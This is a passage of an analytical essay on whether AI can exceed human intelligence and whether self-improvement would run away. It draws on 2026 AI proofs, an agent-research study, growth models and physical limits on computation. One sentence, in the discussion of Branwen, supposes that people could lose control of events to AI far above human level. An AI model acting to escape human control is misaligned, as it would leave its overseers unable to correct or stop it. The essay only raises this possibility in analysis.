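In the autumn of 2026, AI developers announced a series of results obtained in this way. Several concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had been solved before. The extent to which people outside the companies have confirmed the results varies greatly.

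The best-confirmed result covers half of one problem. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had convened the committee, but the physicists published the Lean code, about a million lines of it, so others can check it. They also confirmed that the code corresponds to the actual problem, which Lean can't check. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, and the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

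OpenAI's first announcement, on 8 September, was a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The company said that 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). The proof's origins were disputed from the start (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, 2026). Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

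A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code proves something different from what the accompanying paper describes. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The solution is therefore probably correct, but it is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone until someone establishes where the ideas came from.

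In October OpenAI also published more than 700 manuscripts, which it called raw research data. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a significant error, and corrected others whose mistakes invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but worries about the results that lack a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Outsiders cannot calculate the model's success rate without them.

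Other claims are newer and have less outside support. With the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a thin needle in as little space as possible, in any number of dimensions. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain hard problem. Experts have begun to study both. (Even if the disproof is correct, it would not show that NP-hard problems have fast solutions, so it would not repair or refute the Ingenia Theorem.)

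On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers thin out. He chose the approach, but Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted that he doesn't yet fully understand the proof, which exists mainly as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct. But at the time nobody outside the team had publicly confirmed that the code states the right problem.

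The Yang–Mills result alone refutes one version of the ceiling. A system that people built proved a statement that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. Its makers could not have put the proof into the system, because they didn't have it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that people must understand a thing to make it, since neither OpenAI nor the physicists had to understand the argument for Lean to check it.

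### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, the automatic proof checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two machine learning papers that were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors graded the agents' work.

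The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer complained of a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts to the conclusion that no method of that kind could work.

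The agents' records show poor judgement more than a lack of ideas. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agents could also request AI reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

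Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that reviewers may be harsher when they know a paper is by an AI and have answered the same question their own way. They plan further tests with newer models. The agents also fell short of a standard set by specialists. Few people could write a paper that a leading conference would accept, so the results don't show that the agents fell short of people in general.

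The contrast with mathematics supports Ashby's view that selection is the difficult part. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts on research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. An AI reviewer might provide a test for research that has no such score. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewing tool recognises good work or rejects everything. If it does recognise good work, developers could use it to train better agents.

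These failures are evidence that people had not built a machine equal to a good researcher by mid-2026, but only weak evidence that people can't build one. Inferring from past failures has the same weakness here as it does for organisms, because the systems keep changing. Samuel's program also couldn't beat masters at a game that machines later dominated.

### Narrow systems, collective makers and human goals

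A defender of the ceiling can reply that all of these successes are narrow. AlphaZero can't read a contract, and a system that proves theorems may be useless at judging people. A ceiling on general intelligence therefore remains possible, but the containment argument can't support it. That argument was about anything a maker makes, so it fails if a chess program can contain more strategy than its makers did. The defender then needs a new reason to think general intelligence is different.

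Breadth by itself isn't hard to build. A program that sends chess positions to a chess engine and equations to a theorem prover only has to recognise what kind of question it has received. Language models are already broad. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, although few people could. Such a combination lacks superhuman skill in fields where nobody has a good test to train against. This may be a lasting limit on machines, but it would come from the subject matter rather than from a rule that makers must exceed what they make.

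Another reply is that the real maker is humanity as a whole. ChessFormer learned from a vast number of games played by other people, and even the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that if there had been ten mathematicians like Balaban, the proof would have existed by the 1990s. He guessed that a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no comparable groundwork, is "pretty far off".

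This is a good reply to the transcendence experiments and a partial one to the results in mathematics. It doesn't work for AlphaZero, which used no human games and beat a program that drew on centuries of human play. People invented the rules of chess, the learning method and the chips, but none of those contains AlphaZero's strategy.

The defender could insist that humanity might have found the same strategy eventually. Witten's remark suggests that this is true of the Yang–Mills proof, and it may be true of everything a machine can do. Given unlimited time, people could even carry out AlphaZero's calculations by hand. The network applies about 22 million weights at each of 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes roughly 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 45 years. AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 positions a second, so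 reproducing one minute of its search would take a person around 200 million years. A ceiling set at what people could do with unlimited time therefore cannot be refuted, but it puts no practical limit on machines.

If humanity's collective knowledge limits what machines can do, that limit also rises as people use machines to make discoveries. Each discovery becomes part of what humanity knows, and the next machine can start from it.

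The defender's best reply is that people still choose the goals and the tests. People wrote the rules of chess, stated the Yang–Mills problem and had to confirm that the Lean code matched it. Hansen's discovery about the Navier–Stokes code shows why that check matters. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were weakest at this kind of judgment, such as deciding whether an idea deserved more time or whether a result answered the question.

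This division of labour may be changing. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, generated some of the questions answered in OpenAI's manuscripts, because they are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. But posing a question that a machine can answer is easier than knowing which questions are important. Some of the mathematicians who read the manuscripts were unimpressed, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called parts of them "AI slop".

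The claim that people still supply the goals is mostly true of the systems tested so far. But supplying the goals doesn't limit how capable those systems can be, because setting a test usually takes much less ability than passing it. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can ask for a program that never loses. People can also ask for a better AI system, but they have complete tests for only some of what they want it to do.

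## The view that machines can surpass us without a runaway

Many researchers expect machines to become more intelligent than people but don't expect an intelligence explosion to follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway improbable. On this view, human intelligence is one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people and beyond, and machines can pass that point without anything special happening.

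### Chalmers's argument

People who hold this view reject the step that Good called unquestionable. Chalmers carefully defended that step in his 2010 paper. He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, and each assumes that nothing, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way.

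1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can always design another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the machines would be more than ten times as intelligent as the first designer after 25 generations. Growth could be slow even if the thesis is true, because the thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes.

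Chalmers listed ways the thesis might be false: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish from one generation to the next, or intelligence might have little to do with skill at designing intelligent systems. In favour of the thesis, he pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance, so fairly small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design.

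Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the thesis still holds after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

Walsh makes a related objection, which he considers one of the strongest, that doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, he wrote, but this had not helped them improve their underlying learning algorithms, which people had improved instead. That was fair in 2016, but AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, so the useful question is how much this speeds up progress.

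### A growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in 1995 that makes this question precise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In a simplified version, S is the capability of AI systems and L is the effort that goes into improving them:

growth rate of S = k·L^λ·S^(−β).

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of capability halves the growth rate from a fixed effort.

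Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that effort rises in proportion to capability. Replacing L with S gives

growth rate of S = k·S^(λ−β).

Each doubling takes longer than the last if λ is smaller than β, and less time if λ is larger. The table shows the results for β = 1, with the first doubling as the unit of time.

| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
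| Time for 10 doublings | 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Time for 20 doublings | 273 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Time for infinitely many | Infinite | Infinite | 7.7 |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. If the first takes a year and λ is 0.7, the first ten take 30 years and the next ten take more than 240. Capability still passes every level eventually, so someone can deny that a runaway will happen without believing that intelligence has an upper limit.

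With λ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. No real process could follow this curve to the end. The hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds, which is too short to train a new model, let alone build the chips to run it. Energy and materials are also finite, and β may rise as researchers use up the best ideas. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model that fitted past population growth with a curve of this kind and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a peak of around 11 billion.

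But a limit may come too late to matter. If it took effect only after ten doublings, capability would already have grown a thousandfold in under six years.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much delays alone would slow a runaway. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further progress has become. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, the extra progress can at most double every six months, however much research takes place in between.

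Burtsev also supposes that each approach to AI has a limit, and that progress gets harder as researchers near it. The reproduction number then falls below 1 and the runaway ends, though a new approach could start another. In his illustrative scenarios, going from general AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback. Feedback too weak to push the number above 1 shortens this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he considers shortens it to less than six months. He chose these settings to compare mechanisms, not to make forecasts, but they show that AI could speed up its own development by almost two decades without a runaway.

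### Ideas that get harder to find

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves offered an explanation for a high β. They observed that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but thought that writing the software for it would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which the brake would keep a very long way off.

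Kurzweil replied the same year that Allen and Greaves had overestimated how much there was to understand. He estimated that the design information in the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of it for the brain. The brain looks far more complicated than this because it repeats the same connection patterns many times and learning fills in the rest. He also said that progress in information technology had stayed exponential through many earlier obstacles.

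The genome's size doesn't show how long it will take to work out what the genome does, and biologists are still far from a full account of the brain. But engineers built capable AI systems without such an account. Allen and Greaves were probably right that understanding the brain would be slow work, and wrong that AI had to wait for it. The complexity brake they described may still slow AI research itself.

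Thorstad has evidence that new discoveries get harder to make in almost every field. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches go first. Machines that took over the research would still face the harder problems that remain.

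His other main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and companies maintained that pace of doubling by spending far more on research.

In the growth model, though, falling research productivity like this is not enough to rule out a runaway, because the outcome also depends on how much research effort each improvement adds. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort rose roughly 18-fold, or about four doublings. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research.

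Thorstad argues that improvements add little, citing a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But the meaning of "linear" depends on the scale. In chess, a rating advantage of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a player who gains a fixed number of points each year multiplies their odds against a given opponent by the same factor each year. Walsh points out more generally that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale.

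The proportionality thesis has the same problem, since "10 percent more intelligent" has no definite meaning without a scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by measuring the whole loop, from a better AI system through faster research to the next system. The strength of that loop doesn't depend on which scale they use for the steps in between.

Thorstad's other arguments concern bottlenecks and the burden of proof. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and one slow step could hold up everything else. On the burden of proof, Thorstad discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that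 Bostrom offers mostly plausible stories about improvements that could soon run out. This is a good reason to doubt a runaway that lasts through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker reason to doubt a short one, which requires much weaker assumptions.

### Hard problems

The writer Ramez Naam used computational hardness to argue that growth would slow. In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, and a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. The AI can handle twice the difficulty the team could, so it can design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

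In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computation, whereas an AI could use more computers or work for longer. If it keeps working and builds on each improvement, Naam's assumption amounts to λ = 1 and β = 2 in the growth model. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows greatly but never reverses.

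A broader version of the argument holds that intelligent agents mostly face problems whose difficulty grows very rapidly with size. If so, even the best AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would have only slightly more influence on the world. A commenter on the forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that an AI redesigning its own hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns, because laying out circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve NP-hard problems.

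Branwen replies that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, and engineers rarely need those. Programs have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points. They have also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. An AI can also have much faster hardware than a rival facing the same hard problem.

Small advantages can also add up to large ones. In 2016 the leading chess program was rated about 480 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak, which implies that it would win about 94 percent of its games against him. Its chance of winning would rise to about 99.8 percent over a five-game match.

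Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, shows how fast self-improvement could be if computational difficulty were no obstacle. In his simulations, each program proposed another at random, using its own set of probabilities, and the system switched whenever the new program had a better score. With about a million programs, the number of steps to find the best one grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. But the score was the expected number of steps from each program to the best one. Calculating it in advance took longer than checking every program and required knowing which one was best, so the result depends on a test that a real system wouldn't have.

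Branwen makes a strong case that the hardness of problems won't keep machines close to human level. His case for a runaway is weaker, partly because he doesn't think a singularity requires endless acceleration. He points out that a runaway train doesn't have to keep gaining speed to escape its driver. Similarly, people might lose control of events even if intelligence levelled off far above ours. This possibility is compatible with all of Walsh's claims about growth.

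### Minds and civilisations

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for neural networks, rejected the picture of a single machine improving itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, and that a human brain without them could achieve almost nothing. No individual has ever designed anything smarter than itself, he wrote, but civilisations gradually build problem-solving systems greater than any person. Civilisations have been improving themselves for a long time without an explosion. Science, for example, seems to progress at a roughly steady rate although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

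Yudkowsky argued in a reply the same year that culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to do science. In his view, a difference between brains gave one species access to everything Chollet credits to civilisation. Chollet had also used the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence can't exist. Yudkowsky answered, much as Häggström answered Dembski, that the real world is full of regularities, which let a brain that evolved on the savannah work out how to reach the moon.

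AlphaZero supports Yudkowsky on one point, since it surpassed centuries of accumulated chess knowledge without studying any human games. But chess needs no experiments, and a machine that studied drugs or materials would depend on laboratories as people do. The steady pace of science that Chollet cites is weaker evidence than it seems, because civilisation added researchers and better tools while human brains stayed much the same. That history doesn't show what would happen if the researchers themselves kept getting better.

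His view that whole civilisations do the improving also doesn't rule out a runaway. Burtsev applies his reproduction number to the entire research system, including people, laboratories and computers, and shows that a group of laboratories can exceed the threshold even when none does so alone. For example, if two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's, together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

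### Measurements of AI research

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They start with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700. The return to research, which corresponds to λ/β in the growth model, is roughly the growth rate of this efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.

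A return of 1 would be the exact borderline if each doubling of efficiency also doubled research effort. The test of whether it does uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the feedback to sustain an acceleration, those points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

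Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has risen by about 9 percent for each point of improvement in the models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a later Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points gives the 9 percent figure, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's report is very probably an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a runaway, though it appears to be growing.

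The margin disappears under another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual effect. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors who work at METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

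The 15 percent threshold also assumes that computing power stays fixed, but better AI brings in revenue and investment that companies spend on more chips. This second loop could make up for weakness in the first. However, better algorithms may be of no use until companies have more chips, in which case research could advance quickly while capabilities improved only after companies built new data centres.

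Companies have released figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code in 2021 to using agents that sometimes write entire files. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although its own models produced the ratings. It found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two findings are consistent, because even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

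Spending has risen even more steeply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that researchers had gained access to a new model. These figures show how much OpenAI values the help, but they don't measure how much it speeds up research.

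The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, comes closer to measuring results. Programmers have made the process 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, mostly on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. At the human rate, that would buy a gain of about 4 percent, but the models made only small contributions.

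Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging ones. If that is right, AI research could speed up each time a better model appears, then slow down once that model has found the improvements it can. Whether this leads to a runaway depends on whether each spurt produces a model that can find much harder improvements.

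Rapid progress alone doesn't show that a runaway has begun. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, and more chips would improve AI even without feedback. Burtsev adds that a research system could cross his threshold some time before anyone noticed, because the extra progress would be small at first.

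An acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than one across all skills, since AI systems improve most easily at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as optimising code. AI systems might become far better at making AI training efficient while improving little at medicine or management.

Complete automation would not guarantee a runaway either. Even if AI systems did all the research, progress would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the systems improved. This helps explain two forecasts that seem to conflict. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. A METR survey published in August 2025 asked how likely it was that AI's effective computing power,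 which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters with strong track records.

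## The comparison with the speed of light, and the tests it suggests

People who believe in a complexity ceiling often compare it to the speed of light. Physicists can explain exactly why nothing can accelerate past that speed, so we can check whether a ceiling at human level would be the same kind of barrier.

### Why nothing overtakes light

In special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, accelerating an object of mass m from rest to speed v takes an energy of

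(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The factor γ is 1 at rest, 2.3 at 0.9c, 7.1 at 0.99c and 22 at 0.999c. It grows without bound as v approaches c, so no finite amount of energy is enough to reach c. Between 2010 and 2022, engineers nearly doubled the energy of the protons in the Large Hadron Collider. The protons gained about 8 metres per second and were still about 3 metres per second slower than light.

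Travelling in stages doesn't help either. Suppose a rocket moving away from Earth at 0.9c launches a smaller one forward at 0.9c relative to itself. Under relativity, the smaller rocket moves away from Earth at 0.994c, rather than the 1.8c you would get by adding the speeds. A third stage would get closer to c, but no number of stages would reach it.

Physicists trust this limit because they have tested the theory in many ways. In 1964 William Bertozzi of MIT gave electrons so much energy that Newton's laws implied a speed of more than seven times c, but he timed them at almost exactly c. The formula also has no term for the engine, so the limit is the same for rockets, magnets and any method not yet invented.

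A barrier like the speed of light has three features: it follows from a well-tested theory, the resources needed to approach it grow without bound, and it applies to every method of trying to pass it.

### Looking for the same marks at human level

Walsh lists the speed of light among the physical laws that any thinking machine must obey. But he expects these laws to limit electronic machines much less than biology and chemistry limit human brains.

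Nobody has a theory that puts a limit at human level. The inequality for description length and Alexander's theorem about truthful machines are both sound mathematics, but neither contains a quantity specific to humans. In relativity, γ becomes infinite at the speed of light, but no known equation about intelligence has a quantity that becomes infinite at the level of a person, and it is unclear which person that would be. Walsh points out that human intelligence is more like a spread of values than a single point, whereas the speed of light is the same for everyone who measures it.

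Walsh also mentions limits that emerge from complex systems rather than from any basic law. For example, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates implies that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, a limit known as Dunbar's number. Intelligence might have a limit of this kind too. He sees no reason to think that people are close to it, and little reason to think that it must be far above them. But the correlation behind Dunbar's number also implies that an animal with a larger brain could maintain more relationships, so the number is a limit for brains of our size, not for everything people might build.

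Arguments for the ceiling also depend on the method, and each leaves other methods open. Some apply to makers who specify every detail, others to learning from samples of behaviour or to machines that require proof before they act. The remaining question is how much effort it takes to approach the ceiling, which has to be measured.

### The sound barrier

A steep rise in cost can be misleading. In the 1930s and 1940s, pilots who approached the speed of sound found that drag rose sharply and their controls stopped responding, and some aircraft broke up in dives. Newspapers wrote about a "sound barrier". There was even a formula for it. Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert had worked out that the pressure differences over a thin wing grow by a factor of

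1/√(1 − M²),

where M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. This has the same form as γ, so it also gives 2.3 at 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and infinity at 1.

But the formula is an approximation that assumes the wing barely disturbs the air. That assumption fails near the speed of sound, and the infinity disappears in a more accurate theory. Rifle bullets had been flying faster than sound for decades when Chuck Yeager did so in October 1947 in the Bell X-1, a rocket plane that engineers had shaped like a bullet. The drag coefficient, which measures drag relative to speed and air density, peaks near the speed of sound and then falls.

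If AI progress became much more expensive near human level, that alone would not prove there is a ceiling. The expense could come from a problem with current designs that better ones would avoid.

### Physical limits on computation

Some limits on computing do resemble physical laws. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit follows from thermodynamics and applies to any machine that erases information, whatever it is made of.

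Von Neumann had used the same formula in his 1949 lectures to give the minimum energy for an elementary decision between two alternatives. According to Burks's summary in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann assumed that the brain uses 25 watts and has 10 billion neurons, each of which fires about ten times a second. That comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules each time a neuron fires, or 10¹¹ times the minimum.

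The same calculation with modern figures, 20 watts and 86 billion neurons that fire about once a second, gives nearly the same answer. But each time a neuron fires, it sends signals through thousands of synapses. If each signal counts as an operation, the brain is much closer to the minimum.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic minimum for one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
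| Vacuum tube switching (1949) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neuron firing (von Neumann's figures) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| Neuron firing (modern figures) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Signal at one synapse (modern figures) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 million to 70 million |
| 8-bit calculation on a Blackwell chip | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 70 million |

The energy that electronics need per operation has fallen by a factor of about 300 million since von Neumann's lecture. A chip now uses about as much for a simple calculation as the brain uses for a signal at one synapse, at the higher estimate. (Nobody knows how many such calculations a synapse's signal is worth, so this doesn't mean that chips think as efficiently as brains.)

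Other limits concern speed. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd put the maximum for a one-kilogram computer at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody could build such a computer, because all of its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy, at a temperature of about a billion degrees. The brain processes at most about 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second, 35 orders of magnitude fewer. The fastest nerve signals travel at around 120 metres per second, more than two million times slower than light.

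These limits allow far more computation than a brain performs, but more computation doesn't always mean more intelligence. Von Neumann thought the gap of 10¹¹ meant that thermodynamics was "missing a large part of the story". He didn't know why the gap existed, but suspected that reliable parts have to be much larger than the physical minimum. The practical limit on intelligence may therefore be far below the theoretical limits on computation, but nothing in the physics suggests that human brains are already at that practical limit.

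### Predictions to make in advance

Supporters of a view can interpret almost any result as evidence for it afterwards, so it helps to write down in advance what each side should expect. In the table, the ceiling is the claim that people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Some who reject it, like Good, expect a runaway, while others, like Walsh, don't.

| Test | Ceiling at human level | No ceiling, with a runaway | No ceiling, no runaway |
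|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of further gains | Rises steeply near human level, whatever the method | No change at human level; later gains come faster | No change at human level; costs rise gradually above and below it |
| Models trained only on old material | At best match discoveries that people made | Go beyond them, at an increasing rate | Go beyond them, with each step harder |
| Successors designed without people | Stop improving at or below human level | Improve faster with each generation | Keep improving, but more slowly |
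| Brain emulation and genetic enhancement | Stall at the same level as AI | Pass human level | Pass human level, each with its own obstacles |

The two right-hand columns differ mainly in how gains change over time, so a single success can refute the ceiling without showing whether a runaway would follow.

### The cost of further gains

Games are the easiest place to check whether further progress takes increasing effort, because ratings put people and programs on one scale. Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from faster hardware. Progress did not stall when programs overtook the best human player in the years around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

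In Go, progress sped up near human level. Grace reported that programs had improved by about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. A year and a half later, its successor AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than that version by DeepMind's own ratings, yet needed only 4 AI chips to play, instead of 48.

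Chess ratings must level off eventually, because nobody can play better than perfectly. The best chess programs already draw most of their games against one another from the usual starting position. The game itself sets this limit, which is well above the level of the best human players.

General ability is harder to test. A graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index over time can't show whether there is a ceiling, because companies spend more on AI every year and could keep the line rising even if each point cost much more than the last. A better test is how many points each doubling of resources adds. At Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 points for each doubling of training efficiency, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 equal about a twelvefold increase in efficiency. If there is a ceiling, the number of points per doubling should fall towards zero as models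 approach human level on most kinds of work, even when developers switch to a different design.

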